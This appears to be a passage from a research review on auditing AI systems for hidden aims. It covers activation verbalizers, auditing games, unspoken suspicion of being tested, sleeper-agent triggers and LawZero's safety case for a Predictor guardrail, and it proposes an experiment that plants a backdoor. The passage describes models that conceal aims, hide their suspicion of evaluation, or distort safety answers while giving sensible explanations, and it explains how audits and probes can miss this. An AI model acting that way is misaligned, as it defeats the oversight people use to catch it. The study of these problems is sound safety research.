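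Steering provides some evidence that text descriptions of a model's activations can be accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and reconstructed activations from both versions. Adding the difference to the model's activations produced more odd numbers than adding a random vector. The test was fragile because small changes to the prompt could change how often the model gave even numbers before steering.

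They also looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated this suspicion in more than 5 percent of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The tool also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary transcripts from a coding assistant. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the flags may have reflected the topic rather than a suspicion of being tested. A detector for agents could similarly flag a Predictor that is only processing text about fraud.

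The researchers then tried the tool in the auditing game. According to Anthropic's summary, AI agents with the tool but without access to the training data found the hidden aim in 12 to 15 percent of runs, compared with less than 3 percent for agents with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. This is the best evidence in these studies that auditors can read an aim from activations without first computing a direction for it.

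But the researchers, unlike the agents, knew the aim. They trained the tool at a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. When a tool was trained at a later layer, its output mentioned some of the individual preferences but not reward models. The tool's training text didn't include the invented paper, but the tool started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the paper.

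The tool found the aim in at most 15 percent of runs, so a failed search would be only weak evidence that a model has no hidden aim. Searching the training data from the first stage was much more effective, and agents limited to that data often found the invented paper almost immediately. Agents with access to all the data did worse because they expected the problem to come from the later stage and mostly searched there.

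The tool is also limited by the compute it needs, since it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. The researchers therefore sampled only 50 positions from each answer when they searched for suspicions of being tested. In one evaluation, the model's written reasoning showed more suspicion than the descriptions did, because the relevant passage was a small part of an answer several thousand tokens long. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a simpler alternative, the J++ lens, which reads concepts from activations through a single linear map at each layer. It recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier lenses. But a linear map can miss information that a verbalizer might read, such as whether two numbers in an activation are equal.

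AI companies increasingly need tools of this kind. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading its output may reveal less. Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into inspecting activations directly, although it doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

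### From planted aims to agent hypotheses

People planted all of these aims, and each model had many examples or documents to learn from. In a Predictor, an agent hypothesis would instead get its weight from the prior and from how well it fits the whole dataset. This difference matters little for a thieving clerk, whose emails and transfers are in the records. But there may be no document that describes a strategic theory, so searching the training data, which worked so well in the auditing game, could find nothing.

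Planted aims may also be unusually easy to find by examining a model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small part of a model's representations, which researchers can interpret. A theory that gained weight gradually over the whole of a Predictor's training might leave a much more diffuse trace. The sleeper-agent result may depend on this too, because a trigger switches the model to a different kind of output, which would tend to make the network represent the switch prominently, whereas a strategic theory might change only a single probability.

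Some of the most successful tools have no obvious counterpart for a Predictor. Forced openings and messages in the user's voice bypass an assistant that has learned not to disclose its behaviour, and a Predictor has no such assistant. Trying many varied inputs should still help, as long as some of them concern a question on which the competing theories disagree.

A verbalizer would need more adaptation because it is a copy of the audited network that writes text, whereas the Predictor returns a number. Researchers could train a separate language model to describe the Predictor's activations, but that model wouldn't start with the knowledge in the Predictor's weights. The verbalizer may have recognised the invented paper because it started with the audited network's knowledge.

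An auditing game could come closer to LawZero's case if the agent hypothesis arose from fitting data. Researchers could train a small predictor on records from thousands of simulated banks. In 2 percent of the banks, a thief would steal only from reserve accounts and leave every other record unchanged. Given clean records from a new bank, a well-trained network should assign a 2 percent probability to a theft from its reserve account. The researchers could train a second network on simulated banks where 60 percent had such a thief. Auditors who didn't know about the thief could search both networks, and the researchers could check whether the auditors' tools responded to the presence of the thief hypothesis or to the probability each network gave it.

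## Whether a concealed agent would show in explanations or errors

In LawZero's safety case, which doesn't depend on probes or auditing games, Bengio and colleagues expect a dangerous agent to leave evidence in the Predictor's explanations or errors. The posterior can contain models of malicious agents without itself being a malicious agent. If it favours a theory that includes such an agent, anyone who queries the explanations should find the agent there, and the agent's harms should raise the estimated risk. If the agent is instead an inner optimizer, it can do serious harm only by making many safety answers deviate from the posterior in a coordinated way, and training penalises deviations.

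### Why a false explanation should be costly

A network's answers may not match the information it has computed internally. Researchers call the task of extracting that information *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. Suppose developers train a network on auditors' verdicts, and a thief has fooled the auditors in a few cases. A network that predicted the verdicts would score better than one that reported where the money went, because the labels are wrong in those cases. In an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in April 2026, Bengio described the same difficulty in chatbots. Their answers fit their current persona, and developers have no labels for what the network represents internally as true.

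LawZero's answer relies on the factual syntax and on the Explainer. ELK researchers usually assume that a network's hidden variables are unlabeled, so nobody knows which ones represent a given belief. The Predictor's latent statements are in ordinary language, so a user can ask about them. The probabilities of these statements also affect the final answer, which makes it harder to give a harmless explanation for a false conclusion.

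For example, suppose the Predictor gives a probability of 0.9 that somebody inspected a pump. It puts the chance of an accident at 0.05 with an inspection and 0.6 without one. Together these imply

0.9 · 0.05 + 0.1 · 0.6 = 0.105

If the Predictor then returns 0.01, its answers contradict each other, and training penalises the contradiction. It could restore consistency by lowering the 0.6, but that would make its predictions about other pumps that nobody inspected less accurate. This argument is good where records of such pumps exist, but much weaker for a situation that has never occurred, because no record contradicts the lowered figure.

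In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) treats a probability near 1 as "true", one near 0 as "false" and anything else as "unknown". He claimed only that the confident answers should be right, given enough data and computing power. The network might still answer "unknown" to something it could have deduced, but a guardrail can tolerate this if it refuses whenever the answer is uncertain.

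Most questions about harm have no certain answer, so Bengio rephrases them as statements about probability, such as "The posterior probability of an accident is between 0.01 and 0.02." This statement is either true or false, and a network with enough computing power can get it right. But an honest answer describes only the posterior, so it can be correct even if the posterior is badly wrong about accidents.

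### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. Their main theorem gives an upper bound on the chance that training produces such a Predictor.

Imagine sorting all the networks that random initialization could produce into narrow bands, so that the networks in each band have about the same training error. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band before training. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band. Then

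P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad · R_shell

If at most one network in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training raises that share by a factor of at most 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous network is at most one in a million. This is because the chance in each band is at most the product of these two bounds, C_bad · R_shell, so the average over the bands can't exceed it.

The paper illustrates why R_shell might be tiny with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Severely harming 100 healthy users would probably take many conversations, say 100 safety-critical turns with each user. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns as safe. If 1 percent of the networks in a band make any particular one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is

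0.01^10,000 = 10^(−20,000)

Bengio's 2025 talk includes a similar calculation for the board game Go. If one move in a hundred is good enough and a player needs 100 such moves, random play succeeds with probability 10^(−200).

The paper warns that its 1 percent is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. R_shell is the actual share of networks with the whole pattern of errors. This caveat is important because one fault could cause all the errors. If one network in a million has a fault that makes it underestimate every risk in such conversations, R_shell is at least one in a million. Shared faults are plausible because a network uses the same weights for many questions. When OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned a language model on bad advice about one subject, its answers to unrelated questions also became malicious. That model had learned from many stories about villains,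 so a Predictor might behave differently, but the model's errors were clearly not independent.

An appendix to the paper replaces independence with geometry. List a network's deviations from the posterior on *d* queries and treat the list as a vector. If the vectors in a band point in random directions, the share of their squared length that falls on *m* particular queries is m/d on average. The fraction of networks for which this share reaches some larger value *v* is at most

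exp[−(d/2) · D], where D = v ln(v/b) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − b)) and b = m/d

With a billion queries, of which 10,000 matter for the harm, the average share is 1 in 100,000. If danger requires a share of 1 in 1,000, the formula gives a fraction of about 10^(−785,000). But real networks' deviations may not point in random directions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate can fail if the harmful deviations lie along directions in which networks can vary widely without changing their level of error.

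### What training might favour

Training can find networks that are extremely rare among random ones. For example, random networks almost never play Go well, but training on wins produces networks that do. LawZero replies that such training provides a signal towards those rare networks, and that consequence-invariance, the rule against rewarding a Predictor for the effects of its answers, removes any such signal towards dangerous networks.

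The reassurance therefore depends mostly on C_bad being small. In the chatbot example, if training made every network in a band dangerous, C_bad would be 10^20,000, and the inequality would still hold but would show only that a probability is at most 1. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite. Bengio and colleagues say that neither C_bad nor R_shell can be computed directly in practice. They expect the logarithm of training's effect to grow roughly with the number of coordinated errors. With 10,000 errors, a factor of 100 per error would cancel the entire 10^(−20,000), but not the geometric estimate.

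In a related debate, some people argue that training will probably produce a schemer because so many possible networks scheme. The 2024 post *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* quotes an essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope against this counting argument, and holds that the count provides roughly no evidence. If that is right, a count in which dangerous networks are rare isn't very reassuring either. This objection applies less to LawZero's argument, which has a separate term for the effect of training, but somebody still has to show that the term is small.

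One reason it might be large appears in *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post argues that the model that best predicts the data is likely to be a consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses its outputs for their effects, because consequentialists are more general than collections of rules of thumb. A commenter replied that developers normally fit a predictor to past observations and extrapolate, instead of putting an advanced agent in a box and asking it for forecasts.

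The reply rules out a reward for influencing the future, but goal-directed computation may still have the advantage of being more general. If it helps a network explain old data, training may favour it without any signal about consequences. This wouldn't make the network dangerous unless its goal also gave it a reason to underestimate harm.

Consequence-invariance also protects against some goals better than others. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the released forecast affects the direction. A Predictor that treats up and down symmetrically can push the number towards 0, because swapping up and down leaves that goal unchanged, but it can't push the number towards 5 from both sides. LawZero requires this symmetry of the training process, not of every network the process produces.

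### When the posterior is the problem

The definition of danger uses the posterior's estimate of harm. Suppose a strategic theory has a weight of 0.999, and the estimated harm under it is 1 percent whether or not the system releases an answer. The honest theory has the remaining 0.001, and the estimated harm under it is 30 percent if the system releases the answer and 1 percent if it doesn't.

| Who estimates the harm | Answer released | Answer withheld | Increase in log-odds |
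|---|---|---|---|
| Honest theory | 0.30 | 0.01 | 3.75 |
| Posterior | 0.0103 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The log-odds here use natural logarithms. If the limit is 0.5, a Predictor that matches this posterior does not count as dangerous under the definition, even if the honest theory is true and 30 percent of the releases end in harm. Training would also penalise a network that reported 0.30, because that answer would differ from the posterior.

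Bengio and colleagues separately assume that the guardrail would be safe enough if it ran on the exact posterior. They need this assumption because many small, acceptable risks could add up over a long deployment. But they also measure that safety under the posterior, so the assumption holds in the table. Only a neutral prior and data that nobody has chosen adversarially rule out this case. Bengio and colleagues consider whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards an open question. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the safety case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee.

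The strategic theory would not make the guardrail more cautious either, since it forecasts that nothing will go wrong. The agent could still show in the explanations. LawZero has a strong point here, because the posterior has no mechanism for concealing how much weight a theory has. If 99.9 percent of the weight is on theories in which one actor selected the data, the correct answer to a user who asks whether that happened is 0.999. A Predictor close to the posterior should return about that number.

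The user has to think of the question, though, or the Explainer has to bring it up. The actor makes no difference to predictions about the audited records, so the Explainer gains nothing by mentioning it there. But a good Explainer should propose the actor when the question is whether a payment is safe, because the answer depends heavily on it. Whether the Explainer does this depends on whether it has had enough practice with questions on which the theories disagree.

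The meaning of the statement "one actor selected these data" is another weak point. In LawZero's formalism, a causal model is a program that determines the truth value of every statement. A program that simulates a strategic actor could let the actor choose those values, including the value of this statement. The definition doesn't require the statement to be true in such a program.

LawZero would answer that a theory that uses words in unusual ways needs a longer description. But such a theory could use words normally wherever there are records and deviate on one statement that no record tests. Whether this exception adds too many bits to the description is the same question about the prior that the dispute over malign priors left open. When asked after his talk which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meanings of latent statements would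 drift. He suggested comparing them with the meanings an ordinary language model gives the same words.

An audience member also asked about attackers who know how LawZero labels its data and plant material to exploit it. Bengio relied mainly on contextualization, which would record a planted claim or command only as text that appeared on a website. He added that LawZero would have to secure its data collection. His answer covers false claims and planted commands, but not an attacker who systematically selects which true records enter the dataset or tampers with the program that labels them. The 2026 paper concedes that such attacks remain possible.

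Checks that don't depend on the Predictor's prior would help. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the Predictor with independent verification and operational controls. If an AI agent proposes a software patch, the system would compare the Predictor's forecasts with safety limits before allowing the patch, and could require further verification or human approval. A trial on an isolated copy of the software could reveal harm that the posterior missed, as long as the harm occurs during the trial.

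### Beliefs that never reach the explanations

Bengio and colleagues concede that they haven't fully solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), because a network might have beliefs that it can't express as statements. An inner optimizer could then produce sensible explanations while distorting the answers that safety depends on, and only the increase in training error would count against it.

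The increase could be very small. Reporting 0.01 where the posterior gives 0.30 costs an average of 1.12 bits of log loss. If 1 percent of training queries concern safety, spread evenly over 10 million questions, then 10,000 false answers of this size raise the average loss by

0.01 · (10,000 / 10,000,000) · 1.12 ≈ 0.00001 bits

A large network's ordinary errors could easily be bigger than that, so nobody should expect to notice the 10,000 errors in the overall error, even though they might be extremely unlikely to arise. Developers also can't measure the true deviation, because they can't compute the exact posterior of a real world model. They can only check the Predictor's answers against records and against one another.

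Results from ordinary language models give some support for checking a model's answers against one another. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a single inferred belief could account for a model's behaviour in each situation. One test inferred the belief from the model's answers about probabilities and used it to predict held-out decisions. In highly capable models, the inferred belief accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in those decisions. Weaker models were less consistent. A Predictor whose safety answers don't fit the belief implied by its other answers would deserve a closer look, but a few deliberate lies could easily go unnoticed within the unexplained 10 to 40 percent.

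### An experiment with a planted theory

Bengio plans to use LawZero's method to train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch, then compare them with ordinary models of the same size. In the 80,000 Hours interview he also described fine-tuning larger models, which would lack the mathematical guarantee, and tracking their scores on tests of deception. Such tests could show that deceptive behaviour declines, but not whether an explanation would expose a theory that fits all the records.

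Researchers could test that on simulated banks, where they can calculate the exact posterior. In each bank, either an honest theory or an actor theory produces the records. Every ordinary record has the same probability under both theories. They differ only in the chance of a loss after a reassuring forecast on a reserve account, which is 30 percent under the honest theory and 1 percent under the actor theory. The share of banks where the actor theory holds ranges from 2 to 98 percent, depending on three features of the bank's region. Some banks also have an ordinary thief who leaves marked records, so researchers can count false alarms.

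The proposed experiment would start by training a small Predictor from scratch to match the exact posterior, together with an Explainer that picks up to five statements from a list of 200, including "a single actor produced these records". The next step would be to fine-tune a copy of the Predictor to give reassuring answers in low-weight regions whenever a secret pattern appears in the records. All the test banks would follow the honest theory, which makes the posterior badly wrong in the high-weight regions.

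| Test case | Weight of the actor theory | Exact posterior for a loss | Predictor's answer | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-weight region | 0.02 | 0.294 | 0.294 | 0.30 |
| High-weight region | 0.98 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.30 |
| Altered copy, low-weight region, secret pattern | 0.02 | 0.294 | 0.016 | 0.30 |

The last two rows have the same false answer for different reasons. Comparing the answers with the exact posterior would detect the altered copy but not the high-weight region. If LawZero is right, the explanations in the high-weight region should name the actor without prompting. In the altered copy, they should either do the same or fail to support the answer of 0.016.

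One could train a linear probe to read the actor theory's weight in some regions and test it on regions with new combinations of features. If the Predictor uses what the probe reads, replacing a high-weight region's projection with a low-weight region's should raise the answer from 0.016 towards 0.294. The probe should not respond to the ordinary thieves.

Half of the Predictors would never train on the statement about the actor, but they would train on the reserve accounts, where its truth matters. If a probe could read the weight these networks give to the hypothesis of an actor, while their explanations never mentioned one, that would be an example of the unspoken belief that Bengio and colleagues concede is possible. If the explanations did mention the actor, that would give some support to Bengio and colleagues' expectation that meaning carries over to unfamiliar statements.

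The researchers should also try a check that doesn't need the exact posterior. They could infer a single weight for the actor theory from half of a Predictor's answers about a bank, then use it to predict the other half. No single weight would fit all of the altered copy's answers unless the fine-tuning had changed its other answers too. The high-weight region would pass this check because its answers are consistent with each other.

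The same simulation could test the independence assumption. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many networks from different random starts and searching narrow error bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute a small R_shell, but finding none in 1,000 networks would show only that the rate for such networks is probably below 0.3 percent. Checking whether errors occur together is more informative. Suppose the researchers ask each of 1,000 networks 50 reserve questions, and 1 percent of the networks underestimate the harm on any given question. If the errors are independent, there should be about 120 cases, across all 1,225 pairs of questions, in which a network gets both wrong. Several thousand such cases would mean that the errors tend to occur together, and that multiplying their probabilities makes dangerous networks look far rarer than they are.

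The list of 200 statements makes the Explainer's job easier than it would be in practice, because it already includes one about the actor. In a harder version, the researchers would remove that statement and let the Explainer build its own from a small vocabulary of people, accounts and motives. The people who score the explanations shouldn't know which theory the researchers planted.
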